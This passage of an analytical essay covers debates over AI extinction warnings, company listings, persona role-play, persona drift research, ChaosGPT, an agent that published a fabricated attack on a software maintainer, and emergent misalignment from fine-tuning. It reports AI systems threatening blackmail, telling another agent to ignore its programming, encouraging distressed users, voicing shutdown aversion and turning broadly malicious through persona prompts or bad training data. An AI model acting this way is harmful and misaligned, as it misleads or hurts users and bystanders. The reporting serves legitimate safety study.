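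One form of distraction would be that people who hear about extinction stop caring about bias or lost jobs. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain, and registered their plans in advance. Participants read news headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, its immediate effects on society or its benefits, and then said how much various risks worried them. The catastrophic headlines raised concern about catastrophe but did not lower concern about immediate harms, which worried participants much more to begin with.

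That is good evidence against this simple kind of distraction, but it has the usual limits of a survey experiment. Reading a few headlines and answering questions right afterwards is not much like hearing warnings of doom for three years.

Distraction might also mean that governments, journalists and funders spend limited time and money on the wrong problems. A voter can worry about several problems at once, but a committee that can hold only one hearing has to choose a subject. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the risks of treating AI as human, makes this distinction, noting that Hoes and Gilardi's result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also reports an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential plans for governing AI can obscure documented social and environmental harms.

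A 2023 editorial in *Nature* took the critics' side, telling readers to stop talking about tomorrow's doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), whose author once directed academic work at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, asks in reply why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk and the connections between them. This seems right in principle, but it doesn't help a committee with time for only one hearing decide which risks to cover.

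*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) examines weaknesses in the critics' reasoning. In one version of their argument, talk of extinction increases hype and investment, which draw attention from present harm. But the release of ChatGPT may have caused both the investment and the fear. Even if fear did raise investment, people wouldn't necessarily neglect present harm as a result, since companies worry a good deal about immediate harms that could damage their brands. The paper concedes that executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could be a distraction. The Associated Press described something similar two years later.

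Some of the harms on the Associated Press's list fit the charge better than others. Hacking doesn't fit at all, because Amodei cited the Hugging Face attack when he called for a slowdown. On surveillance and warfare, Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). A company that wanted to steer attention away from military AI would have been unlikely to start that dispute. Data centres are a stronger example for the critics, because an evaluator looking for signs of rebellion in a model has no reason to check how much electricity it uses.

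### The policing of private use

Rohrer's chatbot service was an early case. One customer had used it to talk to a simulation of his dead fiancée. In 2021 OpenAI told Rohrer to monitor his users' conversations and limit the kinds of chatbot they could build, and it ended his access to GPT-3 when he refused. He thought adults could decide for themselves to talk to a machine, and that nobody should monitor their conversations.

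OpenAI's worry about what chatbots might talk people into was unrelated to superintelligence, and it seems more plausible now than it did to Rohrer. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old boy sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicide. Rohrer's case therefore shows that companies police private conversations, but not that they need warnings of catastrophe to justify it.

Anthropic's data policy is the better example. Hussain reports that the company began keeping users' interactions with its most advanced models for 30 days for "security review" and gave customers no way to opt out. Nvidia and other American firms reportedly restricted their staff's use of the models in September 2026, partly for this reason. The policy seems to have hurt Anthropic's business, since thezvi mentions that the company discusses the problem in its prospectus. Hussain also repeats a Chinese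 analyst's accusation that Anthropic hands users' data to American intelligence agencies. But as Hussain describes it, the policy reserves the right to share data when Anthropic considers it necessary, which is troubling but much less serious than what the analyst alleges.

There is a respectable argument for keeping the data, because someone planning an attack can spread the work over many harmless-looking requests on different days, and a reviewer has to see them together to recognise the plan. But if one customer in ten million is dangerous, the company must also keep the conversations of the other 9,999,999. How far that is justified depends on how much harm that one customer could do with a model's help. The argument also covers only subjects in which catastrophe is possible, so it doesn't support rules about romance, grief or bad language.

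In February 2023, Microsoft's new chatbot had been declaring its love to journalists, and some people wanted language models withdrawn from the public. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who was working on safety at OpenAI, wrote in *Should GPT exist?* that he feared the effect of counting every rude or moody reply as a dangerous failure. People would come to see "AI safety" as a code word for "elitist scolds who want to take these world-changing new toys away from us". He also saw contempt for ordinary users in the view that experts know better than to trust a chatbot but everybody else will be fooled. The strong claim about careless users is open to the same objection, since it assumes that the public can't be trusted with what the developers' own staff use every day.

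Aaronson proposed keeping the word "dangerous" for cases in which someone suffers actual harm or gets actual help with something like fraud. This rule works well for moody chatbots, but people who fear man-made epidemics could not accept it. They could still accept his point that if a company uses catastrophic language for trivial offences, it will find it harder to persuade anyone when it has a serious danger to report.

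### What the stock market listings show

The critics gained new evidence in 2026, when the two companies that warned most loudly both prepared to sell shares to the public. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had filed confidentially for a listing, and OpenAI announced its own filing a week later. When Amodei published his call for a slowdown on 12 September, Anthropic was expected to start marketing its shares in mid-October, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI will not go public in 2026*. The prospectus became public on 26 October and trading began on 19 November. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion and a further $26 billion privately, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). It ended its first day with a market value of $1.75 trillion.

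The warnings did not deter investors, who had ordered about six times as many shares as were on offer by the fourth day of Anthropic's presentations to them, NDTV Profit reports. But that doesn't mean the warnings attracted them. Anthropic's revenue had grown by 45 per cent in three months, which is reason enough to buy its shares.

The prospectus is a closer test, because a company has to both sell itself and tell the truth in it. Anthropic wrote that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and, by the Associated Press's count, spent 93 pages on risk factors. SpaceX spent 38, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The length proves little, because companies commonly disclose a long list of risks when they go public, as finance professor Jay Ritter points out in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing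 lists 93 pages of risks*. They also have a legal reason to do so, since shareholders who lose money can sue over a danger that the company knew about and left out.

thezvi, who read the document closely, says Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly, treats most alignment problems as ordinary engineering and plays the danger down "quite a lot" to sound like a normal company. Nolan notes that Amodei has elsewhere put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 per cent. If the warnings were a sales pitch, they should have been strongest when the company had the most to sell, but they seem to have been milder than usual.

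A weaker form of the charge survives this. In their letter to shareholders, the founders wrote that they started Anthropic in large part to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. Critics quoted in Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) complain that the company dwells on disaster and then presents itself as the logical solution. The danger has to be believable for this to work, but it needn't be lurid. Even this has a commercial drawback, because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation and must weigh the public good against its shareholders' interests. Axios expected in *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) that some investors might value the shares less as a result.

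OpenAI's decision not to go public this year is weak evidence either way. Altman said on 11 September that this was an "ill-advised moment" to go public, given everything happening with safety. He may have meant it, but he gave up very little by saying so. Ma (2026), in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*, recalls a June report that the company was already leaning towards 2027, and that a leading consideration was the fall in SpaceX's shares after their debut. OpenAI's finance chief had also told staff in August to expect a listing in 2027, and the company had raised $122 billion in March.

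The timing of the listings can't explain where the warnings came from. OpenAI expressed concern about GPT-2 publicly seven years before either company filed, and Coxon's resignation set off the September debate. At most, the listings explain why the companies made so much of the subject that autumn. They also don't explain why people with no shares to sell gave warnings. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work underlies modern AI, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers. That year he and Yoshua Bengio, a professor in Montreal, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. One commenter under Aaronson's post claimed that academics also make money from worrying about AI, but dismissing everyone with a research grant would leave hardly any informed people on either side.

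The most awkward fact for the companies is that they have kept developing the technology they warn about. METR, a non-profit research group, found in an autumn 2026 evaluation that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. Amodei defends this by arguing that if careful companies stopped, authoritarian powers would build the technology instead. According to thezvi, the prospectus commits Anthropic to slowing down only if the whole industry does. A company that sincerely feared a race would behave this way, but so would one that found it convenient to call for a slowdown it didn't expect to happen.

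Now that the company is listed, announcing that a model is too dangerous to release will cost the people who announce it money almost at once. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that if the company makes safety decisions that hurt profits, its share price will react and investors will have reason to press for different decisions. Each co-founder owns a stake worth more than $20 billion. Such warnings will therefore be harder to dismiss as salesmanship, and critics will have better grounds for suspicion if the company stops making them.

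### A criticism that needs no bad faith

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think the warnings are mistaken and are not much concerned with who profits from them. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change almost everything. Developers have to turn a new method into a useful product, people have to adopt it, and organisations have to reorganise around it. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had redesigned their buildings and retrained their workers. AI can therefore advance quickly in the laboratory without changing society as quickly, which gives institutions time to respond.

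They also distinguish intelligence from power. A highly intelligent system may be unable to do much harm if people limit what it can access, check its work and can switch it off. These controls don't require the system to be benevolent, and other industries use them to run dangerous machinery.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the model is a poor place for the main defence against misuse. A request for a persuasive email, for example, doesn't show whether the email is for marketing or fraud, because the difference lies in what the user does with it. They would rather strengthen email filters, banks and software, which can stop an attack whether a person or a model wrote it. They also think that keeping models in few hands concentrates power and creates single points of failure.

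The 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a partial problem for this theory, because the agents behind it didn't have to wait for anyone to adopt them. Their target was already connected to the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that the failure was in containment and permissions, which they want developers to improve. Their argument is weaker in biology. A bank can block a suspicious transfer without knowing which model wrote the email behind it, but nothing comparable can block a new pathogen once it is spreading, and a vaccine takes months.

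## Can a conversation make a model malevolent?

Anyone can get a language model to write as if it were hostile to humanity with a few sentences and no technical skill. Ordinary users could do this in 2020 and 2021 on Project December, Jason Rohrer's chatbot service, which let them write the characters themselves.

A user supplied an introductory paragraph and one sample line of speech. The software put both in front of the conversation, and GPT-3 continued the text. Rohrer said on CodeNewbie that beginners often made the mistake of writing too much, and got a character who answered every question with a speech and seemed not to listen. GPT-3 was predicting how a dialogue that opened with a long speech would probably continue, without having been told to be long-winded.

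Samantha, the warm companion, and C41N, the "evil AI", differed only in a few lines of opening text. When a friend asked Rohrer whether he could also make a character that suffered, he did so at once. The character begged for release and called him a monster. Rohrer says its opening text differed from Samantha's by a few words. He found it hard to imagine that so small an edit could create real suffering, and the same doubt applies to C41N's hatred.

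GPT-3 computes the probability of the next word given the text so far, called the context. Rohrer edited the context and did not change the model's weights. C41N could threaten humanity in one window while Samantha consoled somebody in another, and both conversations used the same model.

GPT-3 would also write the user's next line unless the software prevented it, so Rohrer had to filter those lines out. The model was continuing a script with two parts, and nothing in how it predicted the text tied it more closely to the machine's part than to the human's.

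A developer might try to prevent characters like C41N by removing villains from the training text. Rohrer thinks this would cripple the model, because its range comes from processing nearly everything people write, "good, bad, neutral, virtuous or vile". A model trained without Hitler's words could not play him in a satire. This is a fair point about fiction, but it also means a model that can write convincing villains can probably be prompted to answer as one.

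### An improviser without a script

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) turned this into a general account by describing a chatbot as playing a role. This description lets people discuss the chatbot's apparent wishes and beliefs without assuming that it has any. The developer's hidden opening text sets the role, and every later line can extend or overwrite it. A user can therefore move the chatbot into a very different role "deliberately or unwittingly", which gives the idea of a careless user some theoretical support.

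The comparison with an actor is imperfect, because an actor knows the part before the play begins. Shanahan and colleagues prefer a comparison with improvised theatre, and they illustrate the difference with the game of 20 questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object, asks it questions, and finally gives up and asks for the answer. The chatbot names an object that fits all its replies. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well, because it never chose one at the start and each answer only narrowed the range of possible objects. In the same way, many characters are consistent with the text so far at any point in a conversation, some much more probable than others.

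On this view, a user who tricks a chatbot into making threats hasn't uncovered its real personality. The model can produce threatening characters because its training text contains them. Shanahan and colleagues say the friendly assistant is also a role, with no "true authentic voice" underneath.

In February 2023, a version of GPT-4 built into Microsoft's Bing search engine declared its love to journalists. The chatbot, which became known as Sydney, also threatened a user with blackmail and complained about its existence. Shanahan and colleagues attribute this behavior to stories in the training text. Love triangles are common in fiction, so a suitable conversation leads the model to play the rejected lover. Machines that attack people to protect themselves are common in science fiction, and a conversation about whether a chatbot fears being switched off could easily begin such a story.

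The account is limited because Shanahan and colleagues were mainly describing a model before its developer trains it on human feedback. That training makes the helpful assistant far more probable than any other character, and their argument doesn't establish how firmly the model keeps to that character.

### Whether goodness summons its opposite

In March 2023 a blog post, *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, argued that training a model to have a good quality makes it easier to bring out the exact opposite. The effect is named after Waluigi, the spiteful counterpart of Luigi, a hero of Nintendo's video games.

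The post gives three reasons, which its author regards as versions of one idea. First, rules tend to appear in text near examples of people breaking them, so a strict rule is evidence that somebody will break it. Second, specifying a character takes a lot of information, but once a model has the full description, it needs very little more to reverse it. Third, stories usually pair a hero with an antagonist who has the opposite qualities.

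The post's example is a chatbot called Bob, whose opening text says he hates croissants. A reader of a novel about Bob might suspect that he secretly loves them and is hiding it from a tyrannical government. The model also treats both versions of Bob as possible. If Bob ever praises a croissant, the sincere version is permanently ruled out, but if he says he hates them, neither is, because the secret croissant lover would say the same. The post tentatively conjectures from this that a long enough conversation will end with the bad character.

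The conclusion doesn't follow from the post's premises. Suppose the opening text leaves a 95 per cent chance that Bob is sincere and a 5 per cent chance that he is pretending, and that a pretender gives himself away in one reply out of 20. A model that weighs the two Bobs correctly will produce a croissant lover in at most 5 conversations out of 100, however long they last, because choosing each word from the mixture of Bobs gives the same results as choosing one Bob at the start. A pretender gets through 50 replies without a slip only about 8 per cent of the time, so after 50 loyal replies the chance that Bob is pretending falls to about 0.4 per cent. There are other reasons for concern, since real models don't weigh evidence this neatly, and a user who wants the pretender can write lines that make him more likely or start again until he appears.

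The evidence in the post is also weak. The post cites conversations in which Sydney turned rude and never turned polite again, but they come from a list of examples of Bing behaving badly. People collecting bad behaviour had little reason to include a chat in which the chatbot turned rude and then became polite again. The post also cites experiments by Perez and colleagues in which models said, for example, that they would prefer not to be shut down. Such answers may be worrying, but they don't show that training for one quality brought out its opposite.

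To test the claim, researchers would need to measure how much prompting the same model takes to produce the bad character before and after its training. If the argument is right, the trained version should take less. The post reports no such comparison. *Thoughts on the Waluigi Effect*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that the effect should not occur for every quality. If a good quality is simple and the training text already contains plenty of both it and its opposite, training for it won't necessarily make the opposite easier to bring out.

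### Measuring how far a model drifts

Researchers have since measured how firmly models keep to the assistant's character. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026), a study partly by Anthropic staff, examined three open-weight models: Google's Gemma 2, Alibaba's Qwen 3 and Meta's Llama 3.3. The researchers had each model answer 240 questions in each of 275 roles, from consultant to ghost. While a model processes text, its layers produce long lists of numbers called activations. The researchers averaged the activations for each role and looked for the direction in which these averages differed most.

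In all three models, it ran from characters such as reviewers and consultants to bards, ghosts and tricksters. The ordinary assistant was very near the consultants' end. Lu and colleagues then defined the Assistant Axis as the assistant's average activations minus the average for all the other roles. A reply's position on this axis shows how closely the model is keeping to its usual character.

When Lu and colleagues pushed the activations of Llama and Gemma far from the assistant, the models wrote mystical, theatrical prose. On a literal reading of the Waluigi argument, they should have become scheming anti-assistants. A milder push made models more likely to claim they had lived a human life, as when Qwen, playing an economist, said it had been born in São Paulo.

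Models are more likely to give harmful answers when they leave the assistant's character. Lu and colleagues tested models on 1,100 existing prompts that pair a harmful question with an unpleasant character, such as an extremist who promotes violence. Depending on the model, 65 to 89 per cent of the answers were harmful, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 per cent without the character. Another language model classified the answers, and its classifications matched a human's on about 92 per cent of a sample of 200.

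These prompts are meant to elicit harmful answers, so they show what a deliberate user can do. Lu and colleagues also tested whether a character affects answers on unrelated subjects. They gave a model one of the 275 roles and a harmless question, then asked it one of 440 harmful questions, for example about ransomware. The further the first reply was from the assistant, the more often the second was harmful. The correlation was moderate, between 0.39 and 0.52, so position on the axis accounted for roughly 15 to 27 per cent of the variation. Much of the rest depended on who the character was. An angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

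Their test of long conversations bears more directly on carelessness, because none of the simulated users was trying to break anything. Three other language models played the users, with up to 15 exchanges in each conversation and 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed close to the assistant when they helped with programming or writing, but drifted away from it when users talked about emotional troubles or pressed them about whether they were conscious. This happened in all three tested models, whichever model played the user.

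The drifting models' behavior was often harmful but hardly malevolent. In one conversation, Qwen encouraged a user's belief that he was discovering a new kind of machine mind, even after he mentioned that his family was worried. In another, Llama became a devoted companion and then approved when the user spoke of leaving the world behind. Both models kept agreeing with the user far past the point where a friend would have objected. This is dangerous for someone in distress, but it makes the models nearly the opposite of C41N.

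Drift was also less lasting than the Waluigi argument implies. The content of the user's latest message accounted for 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. In one case Lu and colleagues told Qwen to play a broker of illegal stock market tips, and at first it answered every unethical question. They then asked for ordinary explanations, such as how a hobby investor should do research. After enough of these, Qwen returned to the assistant's usual range, and when they asked how to get a fake passport it refused in half of the repeated trials. This was a single conversation with one model, but it suggests that a user may be able to reverse drift by asking ordinary questions, which should not happen if the Waluigi argument is right.

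The models in these experiments were modest even by the standards of early 2026, and none used step-by-step reasoning. The simulated users may also have been more persistent or more eloquent than real people. The results therefore show that drift happens without bad intent, but not how often customers of the strongest commercial models encounter it.

### A villain with an internet connection

Shanahan and colleagues think the difference between playing a malevolent character and being malevolent matters much less once the role-play affects the world, whether through the user or through tools such as email. If an agent playing a thief transfers someone's money, the victim loses it whether or not the agent was really greedy.

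ChaosGPT was an early, mostly comic example. In April 2023 someone modified Auto-GPT, a program that lets a language model set itself tasks and carry them out, and gave it the character of a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI". Its goals included destroying humanity, dominating the world and becoming immortal. According to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*, ChaosGPT ran on GPT-3.5 and could browse the web, save files, run code and consult other agents.

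The autonomous AI searched Google for the most destructive weapon ever made and found the Tsar Bomba, a Soviet hydrogen bomb tested in 1961. It then produced a plan to gain more power first by manipulating people on Twitter, within the law. Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* (2023) reported that it had so far produced two tweets from an account with 19 followers.

ChaosGPT also tried to recruit another agent, running on GPT-3.5, to research weapons. The agent replied that it was concerned only with peace. ChaosGPT planned to deceive it and told it to ignore its programming. When that failed, ChaosGPT went back to searching Google. Both agents used the same kind of model, but they had been given different text, and only ChaosGPT plotted against humanity.

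The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #2* judged that ChaosGPT lacked the intelligence and the means to operate dangerous weapons, but used it as an example of the risk from individual bad actors. A more capable agent with the same instructions would be a serious concern. But whoever wrote those instructions explicitly asked for destruction, so ChaosGPT is evidence about malicious or joking users, not careless ones.

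### The agent that attacked a volunteer

A case from February 2026 is a much better example of carelessness. Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. A GitHub account called crabby-rathbun proposed a minor change to make the library faster (Willison, 2026). Shambaugh closed the proposal because the task was open only to human contributors, according to PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request*.

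The account belonged to an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun, which ran on OpenClaw, a program for operating such agents. The agent responded with a blog post about Shambaugh that ran to about 1,100 words and included invented facts. According to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, the agent accused him of "gatekeeping" and said he had decided that AI agents weren't welcome.

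The agent's operator later came forward anonymously, and Shambaugh (2026) published the operator's statement and the agent's instructions in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The operator called the project a social experiment. The agent was to find and fix bugs in scientific software and blog about its work. The operator's messages to it were mostly five to ten words long, and when it reported comments on its proposals, the operator usually told it to respond without asking. The operator denied ordering the attack or seeing it before publication, and afterwards told the agent only to act more professionally. The agent ran for six more days.

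A file called SOUL.md defined the agent's character. It included the line "Your a scientific programming God!", with spelling that was apparently the operator's. It also contained instructions to have strong opinions, call things out, support free speech and not back down when right. The instructions under the heading "The Only Real Rule" were not to be an asshole and not to leak private information. The file contained no instruction to harm anyone and none of the elaborate tricks that people use to get round a model's training.

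Proud, combative programmers are familiar figures on the internet, and one whose work had just been rejected might plausibly write an angry public post. The agent's post therefore fits the account by Shanahan and colleagues well. This is still an interpretation, because Shambaugh's evidence is the resemblance between the file and the post. A better test would be to run the same agent many times with and without the file's combative lines and count the attacks.

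Shambaugh isn't certain that the agent acted alone. He gives 75 per cent odds that it wrote and published the post without instruction or approval, 20 per cent that the operator directed or approved the attack, and 5 per cent that a human was posing as an AI throughout. To support the first explanation, he points to the agent's 59 hours of continuous activity, to long posts that appeared too quickly for a person to have researched and written them, and to a style quite unlike the operator's. But nobody can verify who the operator is, and the statement and the instructions may be invented. 404 Media gives another reason for caution, which is that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had contained a great deal of human activity presented as impressive machine behaviour.

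If Shambaugh's preferred explanation is right, the operator wanted bugs fixed, but the agent wrote a personal attack on a stranger because it had a boastful character description and the operator habitually didn't check what it was doing. Of these cases, this one is closest to the warning about careless users. However, the agent was far from superintelligent, and it later published an apology.

### What remains when the context is gone

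A conversation's effect on the model ends when the conversation does, but software can save text and load it again. According to SOUL.md, the agent woke fresh in each session, and its files were its memory, which it should read and update. Loading the file into the context each session brought back the same character without any change to the weights.

C41N threatened only the person who had chosen to talk to it, and the next user got an ordinary chatbot. That falls short of malevolence, which would not depend on who was talking to the model. An agent whose character is saved in a file comes closer, because it acts in that character toward people, such as Shambaugh, who never saw the file and can't edit it. Deleting or rewriting the file is still a simple fix, but somebody has to notice that it's needed.

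The operator may not have known what was in SOUL.md. The default version includes an invitation for the agent to revise the file as it learns who it is, and the operator couldn't say when the lines about free speech and not standing down had appeared. Shambaugh thinks the operator probably wrote some of the file and the agent added to it. Each revision then became part of the text from which the model predicted its next actions, including further revisions. Rohrer saw a small version of this in Project December, where a chatbot that had repeated itself a few times tended to keep doing so, because the dialogue now showed a repetitive character. He could stop it with a rule against saying the same thing twice, but nobody has such a simple rule for an agent that is slowly becoming more quarrelsome.

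Closing an account also doesn't stop someone from running the same prompt elsewhere. Anyone can now copy Rathbun's instructions from Shambaugh's blog, and the hostile characters that Lu and colleagues took from an existing collection worked on models from three companies. By the time OpenAI shut down Samantha in September 2021, as NDTV (2021) reported, Rohrer had already connected his service to GPT-J, an open competitor. Rathbun's operator switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

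The model's developer can make such text less effective. Lu and colleagues tried a method called activation capping, which sets a minimum position on the Assistant Axis. If a model's activations fall below that minimum while it is writing, the software raises them just to that level. This cut harmful answers to the hostile-character prompts by nearly 60 per cent, without making the models worse on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics or emotional intelligence. Qwen could still play the broker of illegal tips, but it refused the harmful requests or suggested something lawful. The method works only if whoever runs the model applies it, and a person who has downloaded the weights can leave it out.

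## Can users change a model through its training?

Training, unlike prompting, makes lasting changes to a model's weights. Users can influence the weights by fine-tuning a model themselves, by sending messages or ratings to a chatbot whose developer later trains on them, or by publishing text that is later used to train new models. Users choose the training examples only when they do the fine-tuning.

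### Bad code and bad advice

In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that they had fine-tuned GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, on 6,000 examples of insecure code. In each example a user asked for help with a Python program, and the assistant replied with code that an attacker could exploit. When asked about subjects unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model praised dictators, recommended crimes and called for the enslavement of humans. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, meaning broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples.

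As a control, Betley and colleagues kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user asked for vulnerable examples for a computer security course. Fine-tuning on this version largely avoided the broad misalignment. The misalignment therefore depended on what the code implied about the assistant, which had sabotaged the user in the original version but was helping a teacher in the control.

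How often the misalignment appears depends heavily on the questions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20 per cent of samples on eight questions they had selected, but in only 6 per cent on 48 they had registered in advance. The lower figure is the fairer summary, but it may still overstate how often misalignment would appear in everyday use, because the larger set includes questions likely to prompt misaligned answers, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world.

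Training data other than insecure code can also make a model broadly misaligned. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They had GPT-4o write wrong answers to 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, then fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on one field at a time. Wrong answers in any of the fields made the model broadly misaligned, while correct answers did not. When they asked a copy trained on bad car advice for ten quick ways to make money, its list began with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones. A version of GPT-4o that had never been through safety training responded to the fine-tuning much as the ordinary version did.

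Some smaller open-weight models react similarly. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four such models on 5,400 examples of subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice. They then asked each model eight open-ended questions 30 times each and had another language model grade the answers. The table shows the percentage of misaligned answers.

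| Model | Bad medical advice | Bad legal advice | Bad security advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23 | 24 | 27 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 21 | 21 | 27 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 28 | 17 | 19 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 35 | 25 | 27 |

Copies trained on good advice in the same fields gave at most one misaligned answer in 240. But Nadaf cites a 2026 study by Schreiber and Goldstein in which the effect largely failed to appear across open-weight models.

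### Why a narrow lesson spreads

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second program that broke the model's activations into 2.1 million components, in the hope that each one would match something a person can recognise. They compared the activations before and after fine-tuning, picked out the components that had grown most, and tested which of these affected the model's behaviour.

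Wang and colleagues named the most powerful component the "toxic persona". In ordinary text it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. It was also strongly active on prompts that try to get round a model's safety training by giving it a new persona. When they increased this component in the original GPT-4o, the model answered like a comically evil character, and reducing it in the misaligned copies made them less misaligned. Several other influential components were related to sarcasm, including one for long passages of sarcastic bad advice.

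Their explanation is that a model learns from its original training text to imitate many kinds of people, including unpleasant ones. Fine-tuning then adjusts the weights to make the new examples more likely. If those examples are thousands of pieces of bad advice, one way to make them more likely is to strengthen the sort of character who would give them, and that character also has objectionable views on crime and dictators. The explanation fits the control experiment with the security course, since a helpful teacher's assistant has an innocent reason to write insecure code.

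Wang and colleagues found further support in o3-mini, an OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning. They trained it by rewarding wrong answers, without showing it examples to copy. It too became misaligned, and its reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona" or to a character called AntiGPT.

Nadaf tested the explanation more directly on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The model's activations at each layer are lists of 5,120 numbers, and each list can be treated as the coordinates of a point in 5,120-dimensional space. A subspace is the part of that space reachable by moving only along a few chosen directions. For example, the floor of a room is a two-dimensional subspace of the room's three dimensions. Removing a subspace from a point deletes the part of its position that lies along those directions and keeps the rest, so removing the floor from a fly's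 position leaves only the fly's height. If the columns of a matrix U are the chosen directions, each of length one and at right angles to the others, removing the subspace changes the list of numbers h to h − UUᵀh.

To find the directions for a reckless character, Nadaf had the model process the same answers twice, once after a description of the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a description of the speaker as careful. Because the answers were identical, any difference in the activations came from the description. Nadaf repeated this in four unrelated fields and kept the four strongest directions in each. The subspaces these directions span overlapped by an average of 0.51, on a scale where identical subspaces score 1 and random ones about 0.0008. The model therefore represented reckless speakers similarly across subjects as different as code and sport, even before any harmful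 fine-tuning.

Ordinary fine-tuning on bad advice made 27.7 per cent of the model's answers misaligned. When Nadaf removed the persona subspace from the activations throughout fine-tuning, none were misaligned. Removing a random subspace of the same size left the rate at 27.5 per cent. Nadaf also added the persona subspace to the original model without any fine-tuning. As the strength of the addition increased, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0 to 0.3, 5.6, 19.8 and finally 45.4 per cent, while at least 98 per cent of responses remained coherent. At still higher strengths, the text began to lose coherence. Vetter and colleagues used a single component in Gemma 3 to make 62 per cent of its answers misaligned.

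These experiments are good evidence that fine-tuning strengthens a character the model can already portray and doesn't have to create a new one. They are weaker evidence for a cure, because removing the subspace also stopped Nadaf's model from learning the narrow bad advice in its training examples. The procedure may therefore have removed its ability to portray any bad character. Nadaf also couldn't reproduce the effect of the security course. Copies trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 per cent of the time, and copies trained on the same code for teaching did so 4.5 to 8.0 per cent of the time. In measurements of the first training step, insecure code did push the model harder towards misaligned answers than the teaching version, but the difference was only about 7 per cent of the push they had in common.

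### How malevolent the result is

Emergent misalignment is much closer to malevolence than a model playing a villain at a user's request. It persists in every conversation with the fine-tuned copy of the model, affects people who never asked for a villain, and extends to subjects far from the training examples.

But this disposition is weak and inconsistent. Even the worst copy in the table gave acceptable or merely confused answers about two times in three. A model that has just praised a dictator will often give a decent reply when asked the same question again. A system that was trying to harm people would have to keep that aim from one answer to the next, and these experiments mostly tested single answers, not plans or actions. Wang and colleagues also found that copies trained on obviously wrong advice often gave satirical or absurd replies, which the researchers counted as incoherent,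 not misaligned. In the tests by Vetter and colleagues, 4 to 18 per cent of the misaligned copies' answers were incoherent.

This kind of fine-tuning also does not produce a superintelligence. Training on six thousand pieces of bad car advice would not make a model better at mathematics or at breaking into computers, and the fine-tuned model has no abilities that it lacked before. A misaligned copy could still hurt someone who took its medical advice, and the same change would be far more serious in a much more capable model with access to tools.

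The damage seems fairly easy to reverse, at least on the surface. Wang and colleagues took a copy of GPT-4o misaligned by insecure code and trained it on 120 examples of secure code, which cut its rate of misaligned answers to 0.1 per cent. Training on correct health advice worked almost as well. Nadaf tried three ways of cutting the persona directly out of a fine-tuned model's weights, but none removed the disposition. Nadaf also cites work by Dubiński and colleagues in which common remedies hid the misalignment until a particular kind of prompt brought it out. A good score on ordinary questions therefore doesn't prove that a repair has worked.

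### By accident or on purpose

Vetter and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Afonin and colleagues in which narrow bad examples in a prompt produced the same kind of broad misalignment, but the effect ends when the prompt is removed. Lasting misalignment requires changing the model's weights, which a business that pays for fine-tuning can do but people who only chat with the model cannot.

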